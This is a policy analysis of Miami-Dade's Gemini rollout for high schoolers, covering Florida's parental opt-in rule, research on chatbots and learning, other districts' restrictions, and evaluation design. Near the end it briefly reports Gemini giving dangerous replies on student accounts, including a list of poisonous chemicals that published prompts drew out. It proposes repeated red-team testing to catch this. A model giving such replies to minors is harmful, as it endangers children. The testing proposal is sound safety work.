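Parental consent will be the biggest change. Miami-Dade gave students access and then told their parents, but under the state rule it would need parents' consent first. The deadline falls during the summer holidays, so unless the district acts early, most students would first notice the change in the 2027–28 school year. Administrators could create an account group for students with permission, but keeping it accurate as forms arrive and parents change their minds during the year is harder than setting it up.

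### How many students would need an alternative

No consent figures exist yet for Miami-Dade, so this example is hypothetical. If parents opted in 80% of the 105,000 high school students, the other 21,000 would need an alternative. That is five students in an average class of 25.

| Students opted in | Students needing an alternative | Average in a class of 25 | Classes in which everyone may use Gemini |
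|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,050 | 0.25 | about 78% |
| 95% | 5,250 | 1.25 | about 28% |
| 80% | 21,000 | 5 | about 0.4% |
| 60% | 42,000 | 10 | almost none |

The last column is the consent rate raised to the 25th power, with one factor for each student. At 95%, 0.95²⁵ is about 0.28. This assumes that families decide independently. Forms will probably come back at very different rates from different schools, so some classes would have full consent and others very little. But even with 95% consent, most teachers would have to plan for at least one student who can't use Gemini.

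At 80% consent, a teacher with six classes of 25 would have about 30 students without consent. If she used Gemini once a week and spent 20 minutes preparing each alternative, she would spend 12 extra hours over a 36-week school year. Many teachers would reasonably decide that the chatbot wasn't worth the extra time and stop using it with any of their students.

Alternatives are easier to find for some lessons than for others. In Lowd's lesson, a student could compare a page of a real Kennedy speech with the textbook, and this might be better than the simulation. For SAT practice, students could use the College Board's tests, which come with answer keys. Maria Chirino's essay exercise is harder to replace, because her students valued getting comments at once. A classmate using her grading standards could respond during the same lesson, but probably in less detail. The most difficult case may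 be a student who is learning English and uses Gemini to translate and explain a biology text, because a bilingual dictionary doesn't offer comparable help.

Teachers can avoid some of this work because the opt-in applies when a student will be "directly using the tool". On a plain reading, Lowd could type the Kennedy prompt herself, project the answer and have all 25 students look for mistakes. The district would still have to notify parents that it had approved Gemini, but no student would need separate work. The class would also see one answer instead of 25, which would make errors easier to discuss.

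### For and against opt-in

The argument for requiring parents to opt in starts with risk, because Gemini gave testers dangerous replies on a student account. Parents know things about their children that the district doesn't, such as whether a daughter has been depressed. Parents who first learn about Gemini from an email sent after the login works can't decide beforehand whether their child should use it. Opt-in also gives the district a strong reason to explain the product well, since fewer parents will return the form if the notice is confusing.

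In *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from Pre-K to PhD* (Waagmeester, 2026), Andrew Spar, president of the Florida Education Association, a teachers' union, supported telling parents about all potential uses of AI. He also insisted that "additional work is not placed on them [educators] without additional support". The rule requires districts to provide alternatives but doesn't provide money or staff to create them. Unless the district prepares them centrally, classroom teachers will have to do it.

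The other objection is that opt-in could widen gaps between students. Some parents will refuse after careful thought, but others will never see the form because they work long hours, have recently moved or don't read the language it is in. If parents had refused for only a quarter of the 20% of students without permission, the other 15,750 would lose access simply because their parents didn't reply. Many of them could still use a chatbot on their phones, with weaker privacy terms and no teacher involved. If most of the missing forms are from poorer neighbourhoods, they could also undermine the fairness argument that Jose Dotres made for free SAT practice.

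Opt-in and opt-out differ mainly in how they treat families who don't reply, since a parent with a firm opinion gets the same result under either system. Opt-out counts silence as agreement, which keeps more students on Gemini but includes children whose parents never heard of it. Opt-in protects those children from Gemini's failures but also denies them its benefits.

Opt-in seems the better default for a general chatbot with a poor safety rating and little evidence so far that it improves learning. A student probably loses little by waiting two weeks for a signature, while a harmful conversation can't be undone. The case for opt-in would be weaker for a narrow tutor with good evidence behind it, but the state's rule is the same for both.

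Miami-Dade can make opt-in much less of a burden. It could put the consent question next to the conduct-code page that parents already sign, with boxes for both "yes" and "no", so schools can tell a refusal from a missing form. The notice should be available in Spanish and Haitian Creole, which the state's requirement for plain language doesn't guarantee. Schools could then phone the families who haven't answered, and the district could publish each school's reply rate. If 95% of families reply at one high school and 60% at another, the second school needs help with its forms before anyone concludes that its parents don't want AI.

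## Measuring the effect on learning

Miami-Dade does not appear to have published any evidence on whether Gemini has helped or harmed its students' learning. Researchers elsewhere have found both effects, and the effect seems to depend largely on whether students use a chatbot to understand their work or to avoid doing it.

### What the district has published

The district's figures on AI cover access and training. In its 2025 annual report, Miami-Dade County Public Schools counted the staff it had trained and mentioned a parents' guide to tools such as Gemini, available in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. The school board had asked in March 2024 for data on AI's effect on learning, but the district did not say in the report how many students used Gemini or what they learned. It also left this information out of its March 2025 technology report and its February 2026 announcement of SAT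 practice exams. The results of the audit that the district planned in July 2025 don't seem to be public.

State test results in the annual report improved in the year Gemini arrived, but the gains shouldn't be credited to Gemini. Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, the share of students at or above grade level rose from 70% to 74% in biology and from 70% to 75% in U.S. history. High schools only began trying Gemini with students in spring 2025, and the share rose by similar amounts in grades that didn't have it, from 42% to 46% in eighth-grade science and from 53% to 56% in fifth-grade science.

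Scores from 2025–26 cover a full year of Gemini, but they have the same weakness. Every high school had access, so there is no similar group of students without it for comparison.

The district has planned more careful measurement for a much smaller project, the AI agents it asked the state to fund in December 2025. In its request to the Florida Senate, it promised a quasi-experimental design, which compares students in a programme with similar students outside it.

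### The 2026 review of screen time and software

In May 2026 the school board asked for better data on classroom technology in general. The item, Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *Analysis of Student Screen Time and Review of Digital Instructional Tool Use* (2026), came from Roberto Alonso and five co-sponsors. It directed the superintendent to:

- analyse screen time by grade, subject and type of use, including homework
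- list the digital teaching tools in use across the district, with usage figures by grade and subject
- assess whether the district's process for choosing and renewing tools measures their educational value
- recommend suitable amounts of screen time for each age
- report back on 15 July 2026.

The item doesn't mention Gemini or AI, but an inventory of district-wide tools with usage figures should include a chatbot that every high school student can open.

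The findings staff presented in July mostly covered younger students and programs such as i-Ready. WLRN reported that the district aims to limit students in kindergarten through 8th grade to 90 minutes a week on digital learning tools in class. Some students get more time, and middle school students who need extra help with mathematics may spend another hour.

WLRN gave no such target for high schools, where screen time varies more because of Advanced Placement, career and other specialised courses. The only figure that extends to 12th grade is for a tool that students learning English use for half an hour to an hour a week. WLRN reported no usage figures for Gemini, and because the analysis left out work that individual teachers assign, it can't show how much high school classes use the chatbot.

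Daniel Mateo told the board that staff compare how much students use a program with how well they perform, but that "all of that analysis is strictly correlative". He was right to be cautious, because diligent students may use a program more and would score higher anyway. Better usage figures wouldn't remove this bias. With a chatbot, the bias could go in either direction, because ambitious students may use it for extra practice while struggling students may use it to finish homework.

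At the same meeting, Alonso said the district should use only products whose educational purpose is "supported by research and improves outcomes". The board hasn't published evidence that Gemini meets that standard.

### A plain chatbot and one that gave hints

American research can't fill the gap. *Artificial intelligence in K–12 schools*, a Stanford publication, cites a review that found more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 high-quality causal studies. None of the 20 tested an AI tool for students in American schools. In September 2026, *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* (Gaines, 2026) still described research on how AI can help students as "extremely limited."

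*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, in which nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey received different kinds of help with mathematics. The trial ran in fall 2023 in about 50 classrooms in grades 9 to 11, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

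The control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4, but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

| Tool | Practice grades compared with the control group | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
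| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | almost the same |

Students with GPT Base did much better than the control group while they had the chatbot and worse after they lost it. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor's hints prevented nearly all of this harm. Students who used GPT Tutor got practice grades more than twice as high as the control group's, but they learned only about as much as students with a textbook.

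Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an exam loss of 0.19 standard deviations with GPT Base and 0.01 with GPT Tutor. A loss of 0.19 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

This trial is relevant to Miami-Dade because the students were the same age as the district's high schoolers and the lessons were part of their normal course. Gemini's Guided Learning mode is meant to work more like GPT Tutor, but students can easily get around it, so Gemini may in practice be closer to GPT Base.

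The trial was also limited to one subject at one school for four sessions, and it used a model that is now very old. Current models are far better at mathematics, so they will mislead students less often, but students can also copy their solutions with less risk of error.

### Thirty months of homework in China

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. The students started using AI on their own at different times. The economists compared the change in scores of each student who started with the change over the same period among students who hadn't.

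After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on two high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. The top third of students also lost more than the bottom third, so a district can't assume that its strongest students will be fine.

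Most of the harm to learning seems to come from students having AI do their homework. Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated among the about 80% of AI users who finished their homework very quickly and scored high on it. Students who used AI but spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little.

This is better evidence than a comparison of users and non-users at a single moment, because it accounts for how students were doing before they started using AI. But nobody assigned AI to these students at random. A teenager might start using a chatbot for homework just as they are losing interest in school, and their scores would probably have fallen anyway. The estimates are right only if the scores of users and non-users would have changed by similar amounts without AI.

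The study is more relevant to using Gemini at home than in a supervised lesson. It also measured the effect of starting to use AI rather than the effect of getting a school account. A Miami student who already had ChatGPT write every essay may learn no less after the district adds Gemini. The district's decision would do the most harm to students who had not been using a chatbot and began outsourcing their work because the school gave them Gemini.

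### When AI helped

Contractor and Reyes got a more encouraging result with ordinary chatbots. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers randomly chose which computer labs could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI.

Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's average of 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, and they wrote better essays without help.

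Differences in how students used the chatbot, recorded in the chat logs, may explain this result. About 61% of the AI users worked with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, while 9% had it do the work. Most of the rest did both. The students who had AI do the work submitted better essays on the day, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than the control group's. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

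The lab conditions may explain much of the difference from the Turkish trial. Both groups spent the same amount of time learning on average, so AI users didn't simply finish early. Proctors were in the room, and students knew their pay depended on how well they did. A supervised class with a test afterwards, such as Tracy Lowd's Kennedy lesson with a quiz added, would come fairly close to these conditions, but homework that a ninth grader does at home would not.

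*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people, some of whom used AI for tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Participants who lost access to it after about 10 minutes performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The trials were too short to establish whether the effect lasts, but they are relevant to a student who practises for the SAT with Gemini's help and then takes the real exam alone.

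Google's best evidence comes from a trial of LearnLM, a version of its AI that it trained for teaching and has since built into Gemini. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google and Eedi's LearnLM Team, 2025) tested LearnLM on Eedi, an online mathematics platform, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When they got a question wrong, 91 of the students received a hint that Eedi had written in advance, and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor or LearnLM.

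The main test of learning was whether students could answer the first question on the next topic:

| Help on the previous topic | Correct on the next topic |
|---|---|
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 66.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 60.7% |
| Pre-written hint | 56.2% |

LearnLM clearly outperformed the hints. It was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so it might not have been better than the tutors.

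These results are weak evidence about students using Gemini on their own, because a qualified teacher checked every message before the student saw it. The teachers approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts with little or no change, and a review of all 3,617 found five factual errors and nothing harmful. But 44% of the teachers' edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because students were getting frustrated with one question after another. In Miami-Dade, a frustrated student can leave Guided Learning and ask Gemini for the answer.

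LearnLM was also given the question, the student's wrong answer and the likely misunderstanding behind it. A history teacher can't expect the same from a general chatbot, and the LearnLM Team cautioned that the trial offered limited evidence for subjects such as history and literature. The team couldn't measure long-term effects, because the same students switched between LearnLM and human tutors.

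*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) adds to the case for AI tools that teachers design themselves. Any Gem a Miami-Dade teacher makes would still need its own test.

### The report of lower science scores

On 6 November 2026 the Orlando television station WFTV reported that students who relied on AI for research and writing scored 20% lower in science than other students. *Educators face pushback over classroom AI use as grades drop* (2026) credited researchers at the University of California, Irvine, but did not name their study. No published Irvine study seems to match that description.

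The closest study from Irvine, which FutureEd identifies as *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), is about mathematics. Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student there, worked with the publisher McGraw Hill to analyse millions of student interactions with its online mathematics platform, ALEKS, according to AccuTrain's *AI Is Eroding Math Skills with Faster Solutions and Lower Test Scores*. Many students seemed to be finishing word problems faster while learning less from them. Rismanchian worried that the same might be happening in science, but the paper did not cover science scores.

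The science result probably comes from PISA 2025, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Students who never or almost never used AI to draft text for writing assignments averaged 509 in science, against 481 for those who did so every day or almost every day, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The pattern was similar for preliminary research. Writing, research and science match WFTV's description, but the 28-point gap is only about 5.5% of 509. A 20% drop matches the monthly exam result from China, so the station may have combined several studies.

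The PISA result shows an association between AI use and lower scores, but it doesn't establish that AI use caused them. Students reported their AI use and took the test in the same round, so those who already found schoolwork difficult could have used AI more and scored lower for that reason. The OECD adjusted the gap for family background, but that doesn't account for how well students were doing before they used AI. The Star equated the 28-point gap with about a year and a half of teaching, but this doesn't mean that students lose that much learning by using a chatbot.

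OECD (2026) advised schools to use AI with care, for clearly defined purposes and in moderation. This advice is sensible, and the experiments give it some support. But a parent in Miami can't conclude from the PISA figures that Gemini has lowered a child's science score. The Irvine study has a similar limitation because it observed students' ordinary work instead of assigning AI at random.

### What to measure

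Florida's rule will require districts to report how often and for how long students use AI tools. A student who works through a chemistry problem with Gemini and another who copies the answer can have identical log-ins. More use isn't necessarily a good sign, since the heaviest users in China had the largest losses.

Student satisfaction is not a much better measure of learning. Students in Maria Chirino's class liked getting instant feedback, but that doesn't show that their writing improved. In the Middlebury trial, students with AI enjoyed learning more and learned more, but the students without it overestimated how much it would have raised their scores. The district can use surveys to find out whether Gemini is confusing or annoying, but students are not reliable judges of how much they have learned.

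Grades on AI-assisted work are the most misleading measure because they look like evidence of learning but measure what a student and a chatbot can do together. A district that relied on practice grades would have judged GPT Tutor a great success, even though its users learned about as much as students with a textbook.

Tests taken without AI avoid this problem, and Miami-Dade's high school students already take supervised state exams in subjects such as algebra, geometry, biology and U.S. history. Each exam covers a whole course, so it could miss an effect on one unit. Teachers could also give a short paper test on the topic that a class studied with Gemini.

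The district should repeat some of the questions later, because a test on the last day of a unit would not show how the effect changes afterward. The test-score gain at Middlebury shrank by almost half in a week, and the full loss on the Chinese entrance exams took about two years to appear. The district could test students again after a month and check their scores the following year.

Results for English learners need to be reported separately. Part of Google's case for Gemini in Miami is that it provides translations and definitions, which Valle wrote help these students "build fluency and confidence". Translation could help a recent arrival learn biology while their English is still weak, but it could also let them avoid reading English. To distinguish these effects, the district would need to test subject knowledge and English separately, without Gemini.

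An average can hide large differences between subjects and between groups of students. In 2024–25, 42% of the district's English learners were at or above grade level in Algebra I. In English language arts, only 18% were, compared with 60% of all students. The district should also follow individual students instead of comparing English learners' average from year to year. Students leave the group as their English improves, and far fewer families have been arriving from abroad, so the average could change even if Gemini had no effect.

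### A trial the district could have run

Miami-Dade could have measured Gemini's effect by giving schools access at different times. For example, it could have paired 50 high schools by past scores and tossed a coin to decide which school in each pair got Gemini in August 2025 and which got it a year later. Students at all 50 schools would have taken the same state exams in spring 2026, and the difference in scores between the two groups would have been an estimate of the effect of a year of access.

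Every school would still have got Gemini, and the district would have had another year to train teachers at the schools that were waiting. The main drawback would have been a year's delay for half the schools. If Gemini improves learning, students at those schools would have missed some of the benefit, but the district had no evidence in 2025 that it did.

The coin toss is essential. If principals had volunteered, schools like Southwest Miami, which has AI courses and willing teachers, would have gone first, and their results might have been better even without Gemini.

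A trial with tens of thousands of students sounds large enough to detect almost anything, but students at the same school share teachers and neighbourhoods, so their scores are not independent. What matters most is the number of schools. Suppose 15% of the variation in scores is between schools and the district wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The smallest effect it could reliably detect is then about:

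2.8 × √(0.15 ÷ (50 × 0.5 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.31 standard deviations

The 2.8 comes from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection, and the two 0.5s represent the even split of schools. An effect of 0.31 is larger than any effect from Turkey or Middlebury, so this trial could easily have missed effects of those sizes.

Adjusting for earlier test scores would make the study much more sensitive. If those scores explain 80% of the differences between schools, the 0.15 falls to 0.03 and the smallest detectable effect falls to about 0.14. The district already has the scores, so using them would cost almost nothing.

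Both figures omit a small term for the variation among students within each school. With 200 tested students per school, including it would raise 0.14 to about 0.15 and barely change 0.31.

A trial that can detect an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations could still miss real harm. If half the students never opened Gemini and the other half lost 0.19, the average loss would be about 0.10. Students at the waiting schools could also use chatbots on their phones, which would narrow the difference further. The trial would therefore measure the effect of adding Gemini to school accounts, not the effect of AI in general. That is what the school board needs to know, but a result near zero wouldn't prove that Gemini was harmless for the students who used it most.

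The district should publish the main outcome it will measure, and its method, before it sees the results. Otherwise, because there will be scores for several subjects and many groups of students, someone will be able to find one that went up.

Teachers can also run smaller trials. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), teachers at English secondary schools tested an AI tutor called Medly for four weeks in biology, chemistry or physics. Students took a 30-minute test first. A separate platform then randomly assigned each student to use Medly or not, and the control students couldn't open the relevant Medly material. All the students took another test at the end.

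Comparing students within the same schools requires far fewer students. With 1,000 students split evenly, a trial could detect an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations, even without using earlier scores. But a trial of four weeks of revision wouldn't measure the effect of a year of homework with Gemini. Keeping control students away from a general chatbot would also be harder than keeping them away from one company's biology lessons.

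Miami-Dade can no longer run the 2025 trial, because all its high schools have Gemini. But if Google's new default switches the chatbot off, the district could turn it back on in a randomly chosen half of its high schools a semester before the rest. This would measure the effect of restoring a tool that many students already know. It would still be more informative than comparing students whose parents opt in with those whose parents don't, since those families probably differ in many other ways.

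## Whether to continue, limit or withdraw access

After a first year, a district can keep a chatbot on every student's account, limit it to certain grades or courses, require a teacher's approval, restrict it to staff or withdraw it. Once Florida's consent rule takes effect in July 2027, Miami-Dade will be able to choose the first option only for students whose parents have agreed.

### Four decisions from 2026

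| Place | Decision | Scope | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | dropped a plan to introduce Gemini, in May by the district's account | high school students | still dropped in late August, but individual schools could get it |
| Los Angeles | blocked generative AI, confirmed on 2 September | all students, on district devices, for 2026–27 | review still open in mid-November |
| Frederick County, Maryland | banned student use of AI on 7 October | all grades, with exceptions | in force in early November |
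| Utah | offered Gemini statewide from 2026–27 | about 680,000 students, if their local agency agrees | number of agencies taking part unknown |

Chicago's school district scrapped its plan to put Gemini on high school students' Google Classroom accounts, according to *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* (Eng, 2026). Teachers learned of this in August, but officials said they had decided in May, after the district's AI committees questioned whether the district was ready and teachers in three schools tried the chatbot. Eng gave no results from the trial, so it may have gone well, and the district may still have thought its other schools weren't ready.

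The campaign by Illinois Families for Public Schools, a nonprofit, can't have caused the decision, which was made in May. The group suggested that its campaign had played a part, but it started sharing information about the plan only in early August. Chicago also kept Amira, an AI-assisted reading tool for younger children. By late August, half the candidates for the city's school board had signed a pledge to pause generative AI for three years, so the policy could become much stricter.

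Los Angeles already had more conditions on student access than Miami-Dade is known to have had. Merod reported in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026) that students had to be at least 13, complete lessons in digital citizenship and review the district's rules before using approved tools. The district then blocked generative AI for all students while it reviewed classroom use and safeguards. LAist reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) that the district's new AI committee first met on the day the district confirmed the block, which surprised both the school board and parents. Ortutay's Associated Press story, *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026), later described the block as covering only elementary and middle schools, but the district told Merod that it covered all students.

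The block may not last. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and was considering a looser policy by the following August (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). In March 2024 it launched its own AI platform, Ed, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). In mid-November the district was preparing to survey parents, students and staff about what to do next (Yu, 2026, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents about how the district should*).

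Frederick County is the closest comparison to Miami-Dade because its students already had Gemini. Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies* reported that before the school year began, Scott Murphy, the director of curriculum, said the district's AI policy already met new state guidelines. Middle and high school students could use Gemini with a teacher's permission. According to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI, banning it across all grades* (2026), Murphy said Gemini was the only tool the district had evaluated that met Maryland's safety and privacy standards. Daniel Mateo gave similar reasons for choosing Gemini in Miami.

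*Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use* (Rajaee, 2026) reports that the board voted 6–1 weeks later to ban AI use from pre-kindergarten to 12th grade. Board members complained that parents had received no warning and that teachers couldn't disable Gemini on students' devices. They also raised concerns about AI-generated images of students, bullying and bad mental health advice.

The fullest account of the meeting is an editorial reprinted in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *What other newspapers are saying* (2026). Staff had recommended a ban only up to fifth grade, and most board members seemed to favour extending it to eighth. Four high school teachers asked for a full ban, and the mood changed when Thora Mintz, the board's student member, said she preferred one too. Rae Gallagher cast the only vote against the full ban. She cited the existing guardrails and Gemini's value as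 a study aid, and worried that a ban would leave high school students less prepared for college.

The ban has large exceptions. Students may still use AI for lessons about AI, for courses and activities that require it, and wherever the superintendent approves it. TechSpot also lists accommodations for students with disabilities. How strict the ban is in practice will depend on how often the superintendent approves other uses.

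Utah's state board let districts and charter schools decide whether to use Gemini. State Superintendent Molly Hart said the aim was to give students the "necessary skills to navigate a changing world", and the board promised lessons in AI literacy and Google training for teachers who choose to use the tools, according to Utah Policy. Matt Winters, the board's AI specialist, said the state was helping districts and charter schools screen software for security and privacy. Small districts might not be able to afford that screening on their own.

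### Limits short of a ban

A limit by grade is the easiest to enforce because Google's settings already allow it. The school board in Fairfax County, Virginia, voted on 16 July 2026 to prohibit elementary students from using generative AI, with narrow exceptions (FFXnow, *Fairfax County School Board approves restrictions on generative AI, digital devices*, 2026). New York City's one-year moratorium covers elementary and middle schools and affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the city's enrolment (Education Week, 2026).

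Miami-Dade has limited Gemini by grade from the start, introducing it only in grades 9 to 12. It could raise the minimum to 11th grade. The argument that students need AI for college and work is strongest for juniors and seniors, and ninth graders would have two more years to learn to write without it.

Limiting access by course would be difficult. The district could create an account group for everyone taking computer science, but those students could also open Gemini for their history homework. Staff would have to update the group whenever a student joined or left the course.

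Orange County, Florida, which includes Orlando, requires students to get a teacher's approval before they use AI on the district's approved platforms, according to WFTV's *Students face new AI rules at Central Florida schools* (2026). This suits a district where some teachers want the chatbot and others don't. But the rule doesn't block access, so a student who has Gemini for one class can open it at home for another. Frederick County started with the same rule, and the lack of an off switch for teachers became one of the arguments for a ban.

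Restricting Gemini to staff would avoid most of these problems and spare Miami-Dade the consent forms. Singer reported that Iceland chose this option for its pilot, in which University of Iceland researchers will study how teachers used the chatbots. Staff may still object if they are required to use Gemini. The MagicSchool programme that Broward's board considered pausing in June 2026 was mandatory for teachers, according to NewsRadio WIOD's *Broward School Board Considers Pausing AI-powered Educational Program* (2026).

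A full withdrawal is difficult to carry out. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Education Week (2026) that turning off generative AI for entire schools may be impossible, because so many digital tools now include it. A district can block Gemini and still have a chatbot inside its reading software. Before voting for a ban, a board should ask staff to list every product that includes generative AI, or it may ban only the best-known one.

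### Loss of skills

The objection that chatbots weaken students' skills appeared throughout the 2026 coverage. Singer cited a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University that found chatbots may diminish critical thinking. Steven Vosloo, a digital policy specialist at UNICEF, warned that "unguided use of A.I. systems may actively de-skill students and teachers". Joyner, an educator interviewed for Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026), feared that teachers would lose "their creativity, their professional judgment".

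The best reply came from Jorge Bulnes at Southwest Miami Senior High, who said that students already use chatbots and schools should help them do it well. Michael Martin, the Ohio principal, put it this way: "It's not who has AI. It's who is learning to use AI." The premise that students already use chatbots is plausible, since Singer reported that more than 90% of high school students in Estonia were using them for schoolwork before the national programme began.

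This is a good argument against only blocking chatbots, but a weaker one for putting a chatbot on every student's account. Estonia responded to its own figure by having OpenAI adapt the chatbot and by training teachers. Miami-Dade gave students a general chatbot when about 6% of its teachers had taken its training. Many of its students have therefore probably had the kind of access Vosloo warned about. The studies from Turkey and China suggest that students who let AI do their work learn less.

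### One Laptop per Child

One Laptop per Child was a global campaign to give schoolchildren cheap computers. According to Singer, studies of hundreds of schools in Peru found that it did not improve students' cognitive skills or academic results. Vosloo blamed the programme for "wasted expenditure and poor learning outcomes". Its supporters had appealed to fairness and access, as Jose Dotres did when he defended free SAT practice in Gemini.

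The comparison is useful because both programmes began by handing out a tool in the hope that learning would follow, but it has limits. Peru's programme gave children a device, while many students in Miami could already open a chatbot on their phones, so a school account changes less. A district that regrets Gemini can also switch it off within a day and has no laptops to write off. But a chatbot can write a student's essay, which a laptop alone can't, so it could reduce learning, whereas the worst result in Peru was that children learned no more than before.

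Supporters can reply that test scores aren't the only aim, because employers will expect graduates to know how to use AI. Roberto Alonso has argued this in Miami, and Hart and Gallagher made similar points in Utah and Maryland. They are probably right that most office jobs will involve AI. But a ninth grader won't apply for a full-time job for at least four years, and chatbots change so quickly that today's prompting techniques may be useless by then. The subject knowledge needed to spot a wrong answer will stay useful longer, and students can learn much of it without a chatbot.

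Preparing students for jobs also doesn't require general access. Frederick County's exceptions allow lessons on AI and courses that need it. A one-semester course for juniors would give every student supervised practice before graduation, with far less risk of a 14-year-old using Gemini alone at night.

### Young users for Google

A third objection is that a company benefits when schools introduce children to its product at public expense, because the habit may last for decades. Court documents in which Google called schools a "pipeline of future users" provide evidence for this concern.

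Google's November announcement strengthened the objection. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, wrote that Google was using its "search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI", according to Ortutay. About 150 million students and teachers worldwide use Google Classroom, and many American students use school-issued Chromebooks. A district that depends on these products cannot easily refuse a new condition on one of them.

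Supporters have a good answer on privacy. If students will use Gemini anyway, a managed account gives them better terms than a personal one and is less profitable for Google, at least in the short run.

The strength of that answer depends on whether the students using school accounts already used chatbots. In a hypothetical high school of 1,000 students, 700 already use chatbots on personal accounts. If 300 of them move their schoolwork to school accounts, they get better privacy terms. If 100 of the other 300 students start using a chatbot because the school provided one, they face new risks. Miami-Dade has not published a figure for either group.

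Torney pointed out that managed accounts also don't prevent personal or emotional conversations with Gemini. The accounts' privacy terms don't reduce Google's bargaining power. Miami-Dade may be better able to refuse than most districts because it already pays for Microsoft's software, but moving more than 100,000 students to another product would take months.

### Disputes about facts and about what schools are for

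Some of these disagreements are about facts that Miami-Dade could check. It could run a trial to find out whether Gemini lowers scores on tests taken without it. An anonymous survey could show how many students switch from personal accounts and how many start using a chatbot because of the school. The district could also phone 50 local employers to ask whether they turn down applicants who can't use AI.

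Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose a trial found that students given Gemini wrote better reports with it but worse essays without it. Someone who thinks schools should prepare students for offices might accept that result, since offices have AI, but someone who thinks teenagers learn to reason by writing would not. Thordis Sigurdardottir, who heads Iceland's education directorate, told Singer that using less of "whatever makes us more human" is "definitely not what we want".

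The objection to Google raises both a factual question and a question about the purpose of public schools. The factual question is whether school accounts create loyal customers, which would take years to answer. The other is whether a public school should give a company that opportunity, even if its product works.

People also disagree about who should decide. Administrators in Los Angeles acted without a board vote. Frederick County's elected board overruled its staff, while Florida gave the final say to parents. A parent can support Gemini and still object to learning about it after the fact. Frederick County's experience suggests that a district that ignores this objection may lose the tool altogether.

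### Miami-Dade in autumn 2026

Miami-Dade's latest known position is from 11 August, when a message told families that the district was continuing to use Gemini for Education. The School Board of Miami-Dade County met the same day, but its *Excerpts from Unofficial Minutes of August 11, 2026, Regular School Board Meeting* (2026) include no item on Gemini or AI. Local news since then does not appear to report any decision to limit or withdraw the chatbot, or any statement about it from the new superintendent, Rafael Villalobos. So Gemini seems to have continued by default, without a public vote on whether the first year had gone well.

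The board has ordered similar reviews before. At the August meeting it told the superintendent to examine the district's use of artificial grass, including students' health, lifetime costs and the alternatives, and to convene a panel with students and parent-teacher associations. It also asked for a study of whether to pilot a small "Micro-Academy", with measures of success that included academic achievement and parent satisfaction. An item on Gemini could reuse most of the wording from these two.

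The next decision may come soon. Google plans to make its search engine conditional on AI from January, according to LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026). *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported that Los Angeles said in November it was reviewing the condition. When the new defaults arrive, an administrator in Miami-Dade could restore Gemini for every high school in a few minutes, and nobody outside the technology department would need to know. A board member who wants a public decision should put the question on an agenda before the defaults change.

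### When to change course

Before it sees any results, the district should write down what would make it stop using Gemini. Otherwise supporters will find reasons to continue whatever the results are, and opponents will treat the first bad headline as proof that it should stop.

The district should respond fastest when Gemini gives a dangerous reply on a student account. Staff should save the chat and send the same messages from a test account about 60 times. If 5% of replies are dangerous, they would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the test produces another dangerous reply, the district should switch off student access until Google has fixed the fault and a new test produces none. Staff could also run a test this week, before any incident, using the prompts Common Sense Media has published that got a list of poisonous chemicals from Gemini on an under-18 account.

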